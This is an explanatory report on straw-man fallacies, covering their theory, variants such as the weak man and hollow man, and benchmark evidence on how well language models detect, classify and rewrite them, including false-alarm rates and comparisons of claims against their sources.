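# Can language models recognise straw-man arguments and rewrite them to answer the real position?

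## What is a straw man, and what does spotting or removing one require?

A straw man is a reply that misattributes a position to an opponent and then attacks it. Logic textbooks class it as an informal fallacy, meaning a fault in the content or use of an argument rather than in its logical form. In *The straw man fallacy*, Walton says the earliest textbook entry he could find for the name dates from 1956. But Aristotle already expected a serious debater to represent the views of others faithfully, and noticed that a dishonest one could appear to win by refuting something that merely resembled those views.

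Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now judge arguments for their users and draft replies to them. A model may help a user polish a straw man it failed to notice, or lead the user to drop a fair objection by wrongly flagging it as one. How well models do depends a good deal on the exact task. Philosophers have spent decades studying cases where people disagree about whether a straw man occurred, and their distinctions help define the task.

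### Original position, attribution and attack

Ana says the city should close the street outside a primary school to cars for the half hour when children arrive. Ben replies that Ana wants to ban cars from the city, and that people need cars to get to work.

Ana's proposal is the original position, meaning what the opponent said or is committed to. Anyone judging the reply has to check it against that position. The attribution is the part of a reply that says or implies what the opponent holds, here "Ana wants to ban cars from the city". The attack is the remark about getting to work. Ben's version of the proposal expands the place from one street to a whole city, and the time from half an hour on school mornings to all day, every day. His attack is true and is a decent objection to a citywide ban, but it barely applies to what Ana proposed.

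Walton builds on a definition by the logicians Ralph Johnson and Anthony Blair, under which a straw man must meet three conditions: one arguer attributes position Q to another, the other's position is really R, and the first criticises Q as though the other held it. If Ben misreports Ana's idea to a friend over dinner without meaning to refute her, he has misrepresented her but has not made a straw man. Lewiński (2020), in *Metalinguistic disagreements, underdetermination and the straw man fallacy*, separates setting up a straw man from attacking it. Ben could set one up by asking "So when does your citywide ban start?" before he argues anything.

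The fault is hard to find in Ben's words alone. Stevens (2021), in *Fooling the Victim*, points out that such a reply may contain nothing fallacious by itself, and that the problem appears only when someone compares it with what the other person said. Oswald and Lewiński (2014), in *Pragmatics, cognitive heuristics and the straw man fallacy*, similarly call the straw man "meta-discursive", meaning that it operates on somebody else's discourse. If Ana had called for a citywide ban last week, the same sentence from Ben would be a fair reply. So a model that receives only Ben's half of the exchange can guess from how extreme the view attributed to Ana sounds, but it cannot check whether she expressed it.

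Ben's misrepresentation may not have to be deliberate to count as a straw man. The *Oxford English Dictionary* defines a straw man as an intentional misrepresentation, but Lewiński disagrees, and Stevens allows that one can arise from carelessness or an innocent misunderstanding. On Walton's account, Ana's position is the set of commitments she has taken on through what she said in the discussion, including some that she only implied, so the test doesn't require access to her private thoughts. Walton and Macagno (2019), in *Diagnosing Misattribution of Commitments*, grade these commitments by strength. A speaker cannot deny what her sentence entails without contradicting herself, but she can take back a hint. Ana is firmly committed to turning away parents who drive to the school gate in that half hour. She may also have hinted that those parents drive badly, but if Ben attributes that view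 to her, she can reasonably say she never meant it.

### Distorting a view, picking a weak one, inventing one

Ben's reply is the textbook kind of straw man, which distorts a view. Straw men of this kind often drop qualifications, as Ben drops Ana's limits of place and time. They can misstate an argument's conclusion or its premises. In one of Walton and Macagno's examples, a citizen wants to ban beer and wine advertising on radio and television because it encourages teenagers to drink, and an industry representative answers that nobody can get people to give up drinking. That reply misstates the conclusion. In another example, the speaker cites "a number of scientific studies" and the critic scoffs at relying on just one, which misstates a premise.

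Talisse and Aikin (2006), in *Two Forms of the Straw Man*, added a second variety. *How often do we (philosophy professors) commit the straw man fallacy?* (Ribeiro, 2008) explains the difference: one can misrepresent the strength of a particular argument, or misrepresent the state of a whole debate by choosing a relatively weak opponent to answer. The second variety is usually called the weak man. Suppose Ana had offered two reasons for the closure, that children would be safer and that lessons would be quieter. Ben points out that lessons have not started when children are still arriving, and concludes that the proposal fails. He has quoted her accurately and is right about the noise, but he falsely implies that the noise argument was her best. He could do the same thing by answering an angry stranger online who also supports the closure, as if that answered Ana.

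The third variety, the hollow man, attacks an invented opponent. Aikin and Casey (2014), in *Don't Feed The Trolls*, note that it often opens with "some say". Their example is a newspaper column that attributes a crude speech about women to "some left-wing men" without naming one. In Ben's case, it might be "Some people think nobody should ever drive again." There is no text to compare this with, and Walton and Macagno would put the burden on Ben to produce one.

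Views held by groups raise a separate problem. Walton revives a case that the logician Augustus De Morgan described in 1847, in which a critic takes one premise from some members of a party and a second premise from others, then attributes the conclusion to the whole party. There may be no member who accepts both premises, so the attribution can be false even when every quotation is accurate.

According to Aikin and Casey, none of these patterns is always a fault. They describe a speaker who laughs at one blogger's claim that same-sex marriage would leave nothing to stop him marrying his box turtle. She has chosen a very weak argument, but she does not suggest that the other side has nothing better, and refuting it may help the discussion. They think such a move is fallacious when it is used to close the argument too early and to portray the opponent as not worth hearing. This test is stricter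 than the one in most textbooks, so a labeller who follows it will pass some replies that another would flag.

### Loose paraphrases and unwelcome consequences

A fair reply need not repeat the opponent's words. Lewiński discusses examples from *What makes a straw man acceptable?* (Schumann, Zufferey and Oswald, 2019). In them, Barbara says that young parents need more support because having a child means a lot of financial charges, and Alexandre restates her reason in four ways. Lewiński accepts two of these as more or less fair: that a child "can be a financial weight", and that parents "are under economic pressure". The other two, that a child means "financial ruin" and that "it only is about the money", misrepresent her. None of the four uses her exact expressions, so a count of shared words would be a poor guide to which ones are fair.

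Ana, too, would probably not object to a loose paraphrase such as "She wants cars kept away from the school at drop-off." The paraphrase "She wants a car-free street by the school" leaves out the time limit, and whether that matters depends on Ben's objection. If he complains about the cost of barriers, the omission makes little difference. If he complains that residents could not drive home in the evening, his whole objection depends on leaving out the half-hour limit, and the paraphrase has become a straw man.

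Walton and Macagno give a nine-step procedure for this kind of comparison. In outline, the judge identifies the proposition under attack, works out which part of the original argument it is meant to represent, and searches the original text for evidence. If the text contains none, the attacker has to supply it or lose the point. If it contains some, the judge asks whether the attacked proposition is close enough to the real one to count as equivalent. Any verdict can be revised if someone finds a better reading of the text.

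Some real cases are hard to judge even with the full text available. In 1961 the historian A. J. P. Taylor answered a hostile review by Hugh Trevor-Roper with a two-column table that set the reviewer's versions of his claims beside passages from his book. The table looked damning, but Trevor-Roper replied, with some justice, that a summary distils many passages and cannot be matched to single quotations. In 1999 Al Gore said, "I took the initiative in creating the Internet", which his opponents turned into a claim to have invented it. Walton and Macagno find arguments on both sides about the wording, but they conclude that the context, a list of Gore's initiatives in Congress, does not support the opponents' reading.

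Lewiński goes further and doubts that there is always a single "real position" to find. He imagines a job candidate who claims to have written "a number of books" and an interviewer who counts only one, because they disagree about whether to include co-authored and unpublished work. Neither is obviously distorting anything. He has a point about vague words, but it does not excuse Ben, because no reasonable reading of "street" covers a city. A test of models therefore needs either clear cases or a record of how far human judges agreed.

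Drawing an unwelcome consequence from a view is different from misstating it. Walton calls attacking a position through its negative implications "inherently reasonable", and *reductio ad absurdum* does this by deriving an absurdity from a claim to reject it. Ben could say, "If the city closes that street, the traffic will move to the next one, where children also walk." Ana never said this and would not welcome it, but Ben presents the diversion as a result of her proposal without changing the proposal. If he is wrong about the traffic, his argument is weak, but it is not a straw man. It would become one if he said that Ana *wants* to send cars past other children.

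A straw man can be hard to tell from a fair inference because it is often presented as a consequence of the opponent's view. In Walton's main example, Bob holds a moderate position on pollution laws. Arlene tells him that people like him want to return the planet to its pristine state, and that he is therefore committed to abolishing private property and industry. This sounds like an ordinary inference, but it starts from a claim Bob never accepted. A judge has to check both whether the opponent really holds the first claim and whether holding it commits them to the second.

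### Fair restatement and steel man

A fair restatement is one the opponent would accept as their own view, neither weakened nor improved. A fair restatement of Ana's view might be "You want the street by the primary school closed to cars for the half hour when children arrive." A steel man makes an opponent's case stronger than the opponent made it. "You want a one-term trial closure, with exemptions for residents and disabled drivers" is a steel man. It may be a better plan, but Ana proposed neither the trial nor the exemptions.

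People often confuse steel-manning a view with restating it fairly. Younis (2026), in *(Mis)representing the Opposition and Rhetorical Success*, traces the confusion to well-known advice from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who drew on the game theorist Anatol Rapoport. Dennett advised that before criticising a view, critics should restate it so clearly and fairly that its holder would find no fault with the restatement. Writers often cite this as a call to steel-man, but Younis argues that it asks only for fairness and clarity, not improvement. Aikin and Casey, who call the steel man the "iron man", argue that it can itself be a fallacy. Whether or not it is one, a steel man departs from the original position, as a straw man does. A model that produces one when asked for a fair restatement has therefore made an error, even if the result is generous to the original view.

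### Five abilities that tests run together

Recognising a straw man involves several tasks. Walton and Macagno treat diagnosing a straw man and repairing it as separate steps, and for language models it helps to divide the work further.

| Ability | What the model has to do | A good result with Ana and Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Say, when asked, whether a text contains a fallacy | "Yes, Ben's reply does." |
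| Classification | Name which fallacy a text contains | "Straw man." |
| Unprompted recognition | Notice a fallacy during a conversation without a request to look for one | Ben asks for a punchier version of his reply, and the model points out that Ana proposed closing one street |
| Fair restatement | State a view so that its holder would accept it as their own | "Ana wants that one street closed to cars while children arrive." |
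| Rewriting | Change a user's argument so that it answers the original position and keeps the user's own point | "Some people drive down that street to get to work, and the closure would delay them." |

Success at one of these is weak evidence of success at the next. A model could detect the fault in Ben's reply because a citywide ban sounds extreme, without comparing the reply with Ana's proposal. A classification test that offers a list of fallacies already indicates that something is wrong, so the model only has to choose the name. Theorists can also disagree about the name. Walton discusses the remark "as a communist he naturally does not mean a word of it", which textbooks would normally call ad hominem (an argument, sometimes a relevant one, that targets a person's character or motives rather than their claim). Frans van Eemeren and Rob Grootendorst, two leading theorists of argument,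 call it a straw man. A model that gives the "wrong" label there may still have understood the remark.

Seremeta, Flecken and Andone (2024), in *Fallacies and biases*, showed participants political exchanges in which a second speaker used a straw man to refute the first. They tested comprehension of the original argument with a memory task, asked participants to rate how good the arguments seemed on a ten-point scale, and interviewed them to find out whether they could identify the fallacy. The data suggested that how people evaluate an argument is distinct from whether they can identify the fallacy in it. This does not show that the same distinction holds for models, but it is a reason to measure the abilities separately.

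Rewriting a straw man is the most demanding task. Deleting Ben's first clause removes the false attribution and leaves "people need cars to get to work", which still does not answer Ana. A complaint about the cost of barriers would answer her, but Ben never raised the cost. The version in the table keeps his concern about commuters and limits it to the street and the half hour that Ana named. This objection is narrower than his original, and he may like it less.

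### Prompting and scoring a model

A language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Developers train it on a very large body of writing, then train it further to follow instructions and hold a conversation. A user steers it with a prompt, the text it receives before answering. The user may include only Ben's reply or add Ana's proposal, and may also define the straw man, give worked examples, or ask the model to reason before giving its verdict. The same model can answer differently when the prompt changes, so each score applies to a model used with a particular prompt.

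For detection, researchers compare the model's answers with labels that people have assigned. Suppose a test holds 100 replies, of which 20 are straw men, and the model flags 25, of which 15 really are. Recall is the share of real cases found, 15 out of 20, or 75%. Precision is the share of flags that are right, 15 out of 25, or 60%. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

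Here it comes to about 67%. The other ten flags are false alarms, so 12.5% of the 80 fair replies were wrongly flagged as fallacies. In classification, researchers often compute F1 for each type of fallacy and average the results.

An F1 score means little unless you know what share of the test replies are straw men. If half are, a program that flags every reply has 100% recall and 50% precision, so it also reaches an F1 of 67% with no skill. Precision also falls when straw men are rare. If only 2 in 100 replies in a stream of conversation were straw men, and the model in the example kept the same recall and false-alarm rate, only about one in nine of its flags would be right.

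These measures suit questions with a fixed answer. Fair restatement and rewriting have many acceptable answers, so researchers have to rely on judges, either people or other language models. The natural judge of a fair restatement is the person whose view is being restated. A rewrite needs to be checked against both Ana's proposal and the point Ben was trying to make.

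## When asked directly, can models identify a straw man?

Models can name many textbook straw men when asked, but in most published tests they do worse at this than at identifying fallacies with telltale words, such as ad hominem. The evidence is limited because most papers report one average over a dozen or more fallacies, and the few separate figures for straw men are based on about twenty items or fewer. Most of these tests also measure how well models classify fallacies, not how well they detect them.

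### Quiz questions as test items

Jin, Lalwani and colleagues (2022), in *Logical Fallacy Detection*, built LOGIC, an often reused dataset of 2,449 short texts in 13 classes. They collected about 1,700 examples automatically from three student quiz websites, and most of the rest by hand from other teaching pages. The straw man class, called "fallacy of extension", makes up 5.76% of the texts, or about 141.

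In one example, a speaker reports that some people want to cut the defence budget, then says they want to "leave our nation completely defenseless". The example includes both the original position and the distorted version, so a reader can compare them without looking anything up. Real replies seldom include both. The word "completely" is also a strong hint, and a model could probably choose the right label from that word alone.

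Every text in LOGIC contains a fallacy. The dataset therefore cannot show whether a model would leave a fair reply alone.

In 2022 general-purpose models had almost no skill at the task. GPT-3, a predecessor of the models behind ChatGPT, reached an overall F1 of 12.2%, while random labels reached 12.0%. The best system was Electra, a much smaller model that Jin and colleagues fine-tuned (trained further) on examples from LOGIC itself. Their method replaced matching phrases in a text with placeholders to show the argument's structure, then compared that structure with a template for each fallacy. The system reached an overall F1 of 58.8%.

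The same system found most of the straw men (71.4% recall), but most of its straw man labels were wrong (37.5% precision), giving an F1 of 49.2%. The smallest whole numbers that fit these percentages are 21 straw men in the test set, 15 of them found, and 25 other fallacies mislabelled as straw men. F1 for ad hominem was 78.7%, and Jin and colleagues suggest that insulting words make that class easier. Straw men have no such vocabulary. A template may not help much either, because the fault is a difference in meaning between two phrases that should mean the same thing.

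### More than one right label

Competent readers often disagree about how to name a fallacy, so a single correct label per text is a questionable standard. *MAFALDA* (Helwe, Calamai and colleagues, 2023) is a benchmark designed around this problem. Its five authors merged four earlier datasets, discarded the existing labels, and relabelled 200 texts, discussing each passage together. Where they could not settle on one label, they kept several, and a model gets credit for giving any of them. They could also list "no fallacy" as an acceptable reading, in which case a model is not penalised for leaving the passage unlabelled. Of the 203 fallacious passages, 65 have at least two acceptable labels.

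MAFALDA has a separate class called "appeal to ridicule", defined as making a claim look ridiculous by misrepresenting it. That definition meets Johnson and Blair's three conditions for a straw man. Helwe and colleagues give the example of a critic who responds to a proposal to halve carbon emissions by asking whether everyone will have to stop breathing. The annotators used the ridicule label for 20 passages and the straw man label for 13. Unless they listed both labels for a passage, a model that answered "straw man" to one of the 20 got no credit for a good answer.

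GPT-3.5 did best of the 13 models tested. The prompt gave it a list of 23 fallacies without definitions, the whole text, and one sentence at a time to judge. Its F1 was 0.627 for detecting whether a fallacy was present, but only 0.138 for naming it. It applied the straw man label six times, so it correctly labelled at most six of the 13 passages where the annotators accepted that label. Falcon 7B, the weakest model, applied the label 135 times, but it used almost every other label similarly often.

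People found the task hard too. Four volunteers, all with advanced degrees in technical subjects, labelled 20 of the texts, and some took up to four hours. Their average F1 was 0.749 for spotting a fallacy and 0.186 for naming it. GPT-3.5 scored 0.338 and 0.034 on the same texts, so the volunteers did clearly better, but their labels still differed greatly from the authors'. The authors had marked three straw men in the 20 texts. One volunteer used the label twice, another used it five times, and the other two never used it. None of the volunteers seems to have had training in argument theory, which might have helped.

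### Straw men in real discussion

Quiz examples are meant to be recognised, so tests on real discussion would be more informative. But several of the best-known datasets of such discussion have no straw man class, as the comparison by Helwe and colleagues shows.

| Dataset | Source of the texts | Straw man class? |
|---|---|---|
| LOGIC | Student quizzes and teaching pages | Yes, about 141 texts |
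| LogicClimate | News articles on climate change | Yes, about 53 sentences |
| News propaganda corpus (2019) | News articles | Yes, one of 18 classes |
| Reddit corpus (2021) | Online discussions | No |
| ElecDeb60to16 | US presidential debates, 1960 to 2016 | No |
| MAFALDA | Mostly Reddit, with some LOGIC texts and debates | Yes, 13 passages |

*Beyond Logical Forms* (Papadopulos, Alam and Da San Martino, 2026) reports that OpenAI's o4-mini correctly classified about 85% of the Reddit comments and up to 82% of the debate passages. Those are good scores, but they don't measure how well the model identifies straw men, because it could not choose "straw man" as an answer.

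A dataset with no straw man label can still contain straw men. None of the 200 MAFALDA texts was labelled a straw man in its original dataset, and Helwe and colleagues found all 13 straw men when they reread the texts. Since 141 of the 200 texts came from Reddit or the debates, both collections probably contain unlabelled straw men throughout.

Even when real texts have the label, the original position may be missing. Jin and colleagues made LogicClimate as a harder companion to LOGIC. Their annotators read whole news articles, but each test item contains only the sentence with the fallacy. The fine-tuned Electra system scored an overall F1 of 27.2% on these items, less than half its LOGIC score, although the change of subject and style must account for some of the drop. MAFALDA gives more context for Reddit comments by including the title of the discussion and the previous post where available,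 so the model often has something to compare the reply with.

### The Standpoint Rule

The most direct figures for newer models come from *The Facts Speak for Themselves* (Bytyqi and Hautli-Janisz, 2025), which tests whether argument theory helps a model classify fallacies. It uses van Eemeren and Grootendorst's pragma-dialectics, which sets out ten rules for a reasonable discussion and treats each fallacy as a breach of one of them. A straw man breaks the Standpoint Rule, which requires an attack to concern the standpoint that the other party really put forward. Someone breaks this rule by oversimplifying or exaggerating that standpoint.

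Bytyqi and Hautli-Janisz took 43 examples from the theorists' own work and wrote a close variant of each, for a total of 86 items. Only six concern the Standpoint Rule. They tried three kinds of prompt. The first named the theory without listing its rules, the second defined all ten rules, and the third included a worked example with the textbook's reasoning. An answer counted as correct only if both the rule and the explanation were right. The table gives the number of correct answers on the Standpoint Rule, with accuracy over all 86 items in brackets.

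| Prompt | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules not listed | 0 of 6 (30%) | 0 of 6 (49%) | 0 of 6 (13%) |
| Ten rules defined | 2 of 6 (12%) | 4 of 6 (42%) | 2 of 6 (39%) |
| Worked example | 4 of 6 (60%) | 0 of 6 (63%) | 2 of 6 (86%) |

The zeros in the first row are less bad than they look, because a model could score only by recalling one particular theory's name for its rule against straw men. Answering "straw man" would presumably not have been enough.

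Defining the rules in the prompt helped all three models identify straw men, even though it lowered the overall accuracy of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The improvement may not reflect better understanding, because a model that gives one answer more often will be right more often on the items where that answer is correct. With the definitions, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also began to misclassify every breach of the rule about choosing argument schemes as a breach of the Standpoint Rule or the Validity Rule.

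When given a worked example, GPT-4o scored 33% on straw men and 86% overall. The gap is especially surprising because the worked example came from the same class as the item being tested, so the prompt had already named the right rule. But there were only six straw-man items, made up of three textbook examples and three near-copies, so the result could come from GPT-4o handling one example well and two badly.

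The paper also contains four items on a related rule, which forbids exaggerating a premise that the opponent left unexpressed. Bytyqi and Hautli-Janisz describe such exaggeration as a special case of the straw man. With a worked example, GPT-4o got all four right. Across both rules, it scored 6 out of 10, GPT-3.5 scored 4 and GPT-4 scored 2. In many of the errors on the unexpressed-premise items, the model named the Standpoint Rule instead. A model that does this has arguably recognised the straw man and missed only the subtype, but its answer is marked wrong under the strict scoring.

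Bytyqi and Hautli-Janisz then ran a larger test on 197 texts from LOGIC, and GPT-4o's accuracy fell to 23%. The test doesn't settle the matter, because they left out the fallacy of extension, which they could not map reliably onto one of the ten rules.

### Reasoning before answering

In *ArgBench*, Ajjour, Quensel and colleagues (2026) reran LOGIC as one of 46 argumentation tasks, with the fallacies defined in the prompt. They give separate fallacy scores for three models (Mistral-22b, Qwen3-32b and Llama-3.3-70b). Each score is the average F1 over the 13 classes, with no separate figure for straw men.

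| Prompt | Mistral-22b | Qwen3-32b | Llama-3.3-70b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions only | 0.283 | 0.402 | 0.483 |
| Four examples added | 0.368 | 0.427 | 0.514 |
| Reasoning step by step | 0.328 | 0.214 | 0.300 |

On a later version of the presidential debate data, the same models never scored above 0.126. That task is much harder, since a model has to mark the exact passage as well as name the fallacy. All three scored at least 0.81 with their best prompt when they only had to say whether a comment was ad hominem. Part of that gap comes from having two possible answers instead of thirteen.

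Step-by-step reasoning hurt two of the three models, which is odd because comparing a reply with the original position seems like a task where it should help. One explanation for Qwen3-32b's result is that it used up its allotted length before giving an answer on 78% of the items in ArgBench's argument reasoning tasks, and Ajjour and colleagues then assigned it a random label. Its score of 0.214 therefore reflects the length limit at least as much as any ability to recognise fallacies.

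One of these unfinished answers involves the straw man class. A student tells a professor that she deserves an A because she studied during her grandmother's funeral and passed up a heart transplant. The correct label is appeal to emotion. Qwen3-32b mentioned that label early in its reasoning, then turned to the fallacy of extension. It correctly wrote that this fallacy means attacking an exaggerated version of an opponent's position, whereas the student was exaggerating her own actions, and the output broke off there. This is a single example, and it looks more like a failure to stop reasoning than confusion about what a straw man is.

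### Prompts that add questions or patterns

Two groups have tried to improve classification by giving the model more to work with than a list of names. Jeong, Jang and Park (2025), in *Large Language Models Are Better Logical Fallacy Reasoners*, had models ask questions about the text first. Their method has four steps:

1. GPT-3.5 writes a counterargument to the text, an explanation of its reasoning and a statement of its goal.
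2. A model turns each of these into a question about the text. For an argument that Annie must like Starbucks because all girls do, the goal leads to a question about the speaker's attitude to girls.
3. The classifying model labels the text once with each question, and the method records how probable the model considered its own answer.
4. A final prompt contains all three questions, ranked by that confidence, and asks for one label.

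On LOGIC, this raised GPT-4's accuracy from 40% to 49%. Of the three kinds of question, those based on explanations helped most and those based on counterarguments least. But Jeong and colleagues single out the straw man as one of the simpler fallacies that counterarguments suit. That makes sense, since the obvious reply to a straw man is "that isn't what they said". Their evidence is a ranking of methods for GPT-3.5, averaged across datasets, so it doesn't show how many straw men the model identified correctly.

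Papadopulos and colleagues gave the model patterns instead of questions. Llama-3.3-70B first explained why each training text in LOGIC contained the fallacy it was labelled with. Then o4-mini read all the texts and explanations for one class at a time and extracted recurring patterns, keeping small connecting words and replacing the subject matter with placeholders. This produced roughly three to six patterns per class, and the researchers kept the set that worked best on separate validation texts. o4-mini matched one straw man to a pattern in which, essentially, X proposes Y and the response exaggerates Y into something extreme. At test time the model received the text and the patterns, and either named the fallacy directly or chose the closest pattern first.

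Given only the list of fallacy names, o4-mini classified 61.7% of the LOGIC test texts correctly and GPT-4o 62.7%. Adding patterns raised these figures to 72.2% and 73.2%. The best result, 74.2%, came from o4-mini when the prompt also contained the most similar training example from each class, with an explanation. With those examples but no patterns, o4-mini scored about 70%. Papadopulos and colleagues compare their results with the 49% that Jeong and colleagues reached, but GPT-4o's score of 62.7% without patterns already accounts for more than half of that gap.

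For straw men the gains are harder to judge. Papadopulos and colleagues split the fallacies into eight with a clear logical form and five, including the straw man, that depend more on meaning and context. When models had to match patterns, accuracy on the second group was on average 22% lower. The researchers describe results on straw men as moderate.

In one example from the paper, a teaching assistant says the homework was harder than expected and suggests a few extra points for students who completed it. The professor replies that if everyone gets a perfect score for no reason, students will stop working hard. The researchers asked four models to write out the structure of this exchange, match it to a pattern and then name the fallacy. Only o4-mini got it right, identifying the professor's reply as a response to an exaggerated version of the proposal.

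The other three models made different errors. GPT-4.1-mini recorded both the extra points and the perfect score, but labelled the professor's reply a slippery slope. Llama-3.3-70B wrote down only the professor's version, which left no original position to compare it with. Gemma-3-27b attributed the assistant's real proposal to the professor, writing that giving *extra points* would stop students from working, so its analysis no longer contained a straw man. The last two errors happened before the models chose a label, so a better definition of the straw man would probably not have prevented them, but a prompt that required the models to state both positions separately might have.

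Some of the remaining errors may be reasonable answers that the benchmark marks wrong. Papadopulos and colleagues let o4-mini list the five closest patterns for each text. Its first choice led to the right label for 66.7% of texts, one of its first two for 75.1%, and one of the five for 88.5%. They give an example in which the first choice was reasonable but wrong according to LOGIC. The model would presumably have scored higher on a benchmark that accepted several labels, as MAFALDA does.

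All of these scores are for models older than the best ones in use at the end of 2026. The newest models tested in the two 2026 papers, such as o4-mini, GPT-4.1 and Qwen3, date from 2025. Accuracy on LOGIC with a plain prompt rose from 12% for GPT-3 to more than 60% for GPT-4o and o4-mini, and today's models probably do better still. But a high score on LOGIC would be weak evidence of a model's ability, because the questions come from public websites and newer models may well have been trained on them and their answers.

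## How often do models flag a fair reply, and do they check it against the original?

In tests published in 2026, Llama and Claude models wrongly flagged between 9% and 74% of sound arguments as fallacious. The rate depended heavily on the model and the wording of the question, and none of these figures is specific to straw men. There is little evidence that models check a reply against the original position, because most tests don't include that position. When researchers did give models a source to compare with a claim, the models made poor use of it, but all of those models are now old.

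### Judging a reply without the original

Without Ana's proposal, a model can only look for signs that often accompany a straw man. Phrases such as "so you want" or "so you think" introduce a restatement of someone's view. Exaggeration suggests that the restatement goes too far, and a hostile tone suggests that the speaker isn't trying to be fair.

*SemEval-2020 Task 11* (2020), a research competition on detecting propaganda in news articles, illustrates the straw man with an exchange that has two of these signs. Mike says he doesn't believe in any gods. Zebedee answers "So you think that we are here by accident", and adds that Mike must think the universe created itself. The explanation printed with the example is based on what does and doesn't follow from Mike's one claim, not on the phrase "So you think" or the exaggeration. This is possible only because the example includes Mike's claim.

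Each sign can mislead. Here are four replies Ben might make to Ana's proposal to close one street for half an hour.

| Ben's reply | Sign present | Straw man? |
|---|---|---|
| "So you want that street closed while the children arrive?" | Opening phrase | No |
| "Ana's latest bright idea is to close the school street at drop-off. Good grief." | Mocking tone | No |
| "Ana wants to ban cars from the city, but people need them to get to work." | Exaggeration | Yes, unless she has called for such a ban |
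| "Ana makes a thoughtful case for closing the street to cars, but residents have to drive home in the evening." | None | Yes, because it drops the half-hour limit |

A model that relied on signs would probably flag the first two replies and pass the third. It would be right about the third, but it would give the same answer if Ana really had called for a citywide ban.

Polite, closely worded distortions like the last one may also be the most persuasive. *The Table of Media Bias Elements* (2026), a catalogue of biased sentence types, cites work by Schumann and colleagues suggesting that a straw man is more effective when it stays close to the original wording than when it rephrases it indirectly. If so, surface signs are least useful for detecting the most persuasive straw men.

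Background knowledge can sometimes replace checking the original. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026) examines sentences in language technology papers that say the authors did one thing "rather than" another. Annotators see a single sentence and decide whether the rejected alternative is one that no competent author in the field would defend, such as picking answers at random. Someone who knows the field can often judge this from the sentence alone. This works for something like a hollow man, where the question is whether anyone holds the view, but it can't establish what a particular opponent said. Many of these sentences may not attribute the alternative to anyone.

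The annotators could also answer "Unsure", which seems sensible when the evidence is missing. *CoCoLoFa* (2024), a dataset of comments on news articles, includes a similar option for models. In one of its prompts, the model receives the article's title and the comment being answered, and can output "unknown" if the information is insufficient, whereas with only yes or no available it would have to guess.

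### What the test items supply

Published examples of the straw man usually include the original argument because they are meant to teach. The defence-budget example from Jin and colleagues, the homework example from Papadopulos and colleagues, and Zebedee's reply to Mike all include it. *The Table of Media Bias Elements* is an exception, as its example is one sarcastic sentence asking whether all other methods of informing people correctly "have unfortunately been exhausted". A reader can't tell whom the writer is answering or what that person said.

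Test items often supply less than these teaching examples do.

| Test material | What the model or annotator sees | Straw man class? |
|---|---|---|
| LOGIC | A short text, which sometimes includes both sides | Yes, about 141 texts |
| LogicClimate | One sentence from an article | Yes, about 53 sentences |
| MAFALDA | The whole text, with the discussion title and previous post for Reddit comments where available | Yes, 13 passages |
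| CoCoLoFa | The comment, the article's title and the comment it answers | No |
| The "rather than" study | One sentence | Yes, under its own definition |

LOGIC, LogicClimate and MAFALDA contain roughly 207 straw men, but only the 13 in MAFALDA could include the surrounding discussion by design. A straw man in LOGIC appears with the original position only if the person who wrote the quiz question included both positions. A model could therefore score well on most of these items by reading surface signs.

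Definitions don't solve the problem either. *Truth or Sophistry?* (2026), which introduces the LoFa benchmark, defines the straw man as attacking something other than what the opponent "actually intends". Its annotators check generated arguments against such definitions, but a generated argument has no real opponent, so they can apply this one only if the text includes the opponent's intended position.

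### Claims that misrepresent a scientific study

Research on health misinformation comes closer to testing the comparison needed to detect a straw man. Many false health claims cite a real study that doesn't support them, so a judge has to compare what the claim attributes to the study with what the study says. These claims are not straw men, because the people making them cite the study as proof and don't attack it.

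*Missci* (Glockner, Hou and colleagues, 2024) uses 184 such claims from fact-checking articles. One is that hydroxychloroquine cures COVID-19. The study behind it found that chloroquine, a related drug, reduced coronavirus infection, but it tested cell cultures and the virus that causes SARS. Someone who saw only the claim, or only the accurate finding, could not detect the problem.

Each test item gives a model the claim, the accurate finding it is based on, and another fact about the study that undermines the claim. The model has to write out the false assumption that would connect the study to the claim, such as that results in cells carry over to people, and choose the fallacy from nine types. Annotators found 435 such gaps between study and claim, an average of 2.4 per claim.

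GPT-4 ranked the right fallacy first for 32% of the gaps in the test set, compared with 22% for Llama 2 (70B) and 13% for random guessing. It was better at describing the problem than at labelling it. People who read a sample of its answers judged that, with its better prompt, about 87% of the assumptions it wrote would plausibly bridge the gap, but only about 50% also had the right label. For Llama 2, at most 23% of the assumptions were plausible. GPT-4 could evidently compare a claim with its source to some extent when someone had already picked out the relevant facts and told it that something was wrong.

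Neither condition holds in ordinary use. The facts in Missci are short paraphrases from fact-checkers who were explaining the error to the public. Every claim in the dataset is also false, so, as Glockner and colleagues acknowledge, it cannot show what a model would do with an accurate claim.

The same group addressed both problems in a follow-up, MissciPlus (Glockner, Hou and colleagues, 2024, *Grounding Fallacies Misrepresenting Scientific Publications in Evidence*), which replaced the paraphrases with passages from the studies themselves. GPT-4 Turbo found at least one of the annotated fallacies in up to 62% of the claims when given the paraphrases, but in at most 50% when given the real passages. These figures are rough because the automatic judge that scored the answers agreed with human judgments only about 80% of the time.

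They also asked models whether each claim was true, first without the passages and then with them. For comparison, they used 100 accurate health claims from two other datasets.

| Model | False claims accepted, no passages | False claims accepted, with passages | Accurate claims accepted, with passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 0% | 24% | 59% |
| Llama 3 (8B) | 8% | 44% | 80% |
| GPT-3.5 | 2% | 39% | 78% |
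| GPT-4 | 4% | 27% | 55% |

Every model accepted more false claims when it could read the study. The low figures in the first column are probably due in large part to memory, since fact-checkers had already debunked these claims publicly. Even so, a model that carefully compared the claim with the study should not have done worse than it did without the study. The passages share vocabulary with the claim and contain the part of it that is true, and the models seem to have taken this as support. Models might make the same mistake with a straw man worded much like the original.

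The models erred in the opposite direction when asked about fallacies. In a preliminary test, Glockner and colleagues allowed the answer "no fallacy" and counted how often each model found one anyway. Llama 2 (70B) found a fallacy in 98.8% of the false claims and 99.3% of the accurate ones. Llama 3 (8B) found one in 88% of the false claims and 78% of the accurate ones. GPT-3.5 flagged accurate claims (92%) more often than false ones (85%). So a model such as GPT-3.5 would accept most accurate claims when asked whether they were true, but find fallacies in nearly all of them when asked about fallacies. The models' answers seem to have depended more on the question than on a comparison of the claim with the original.

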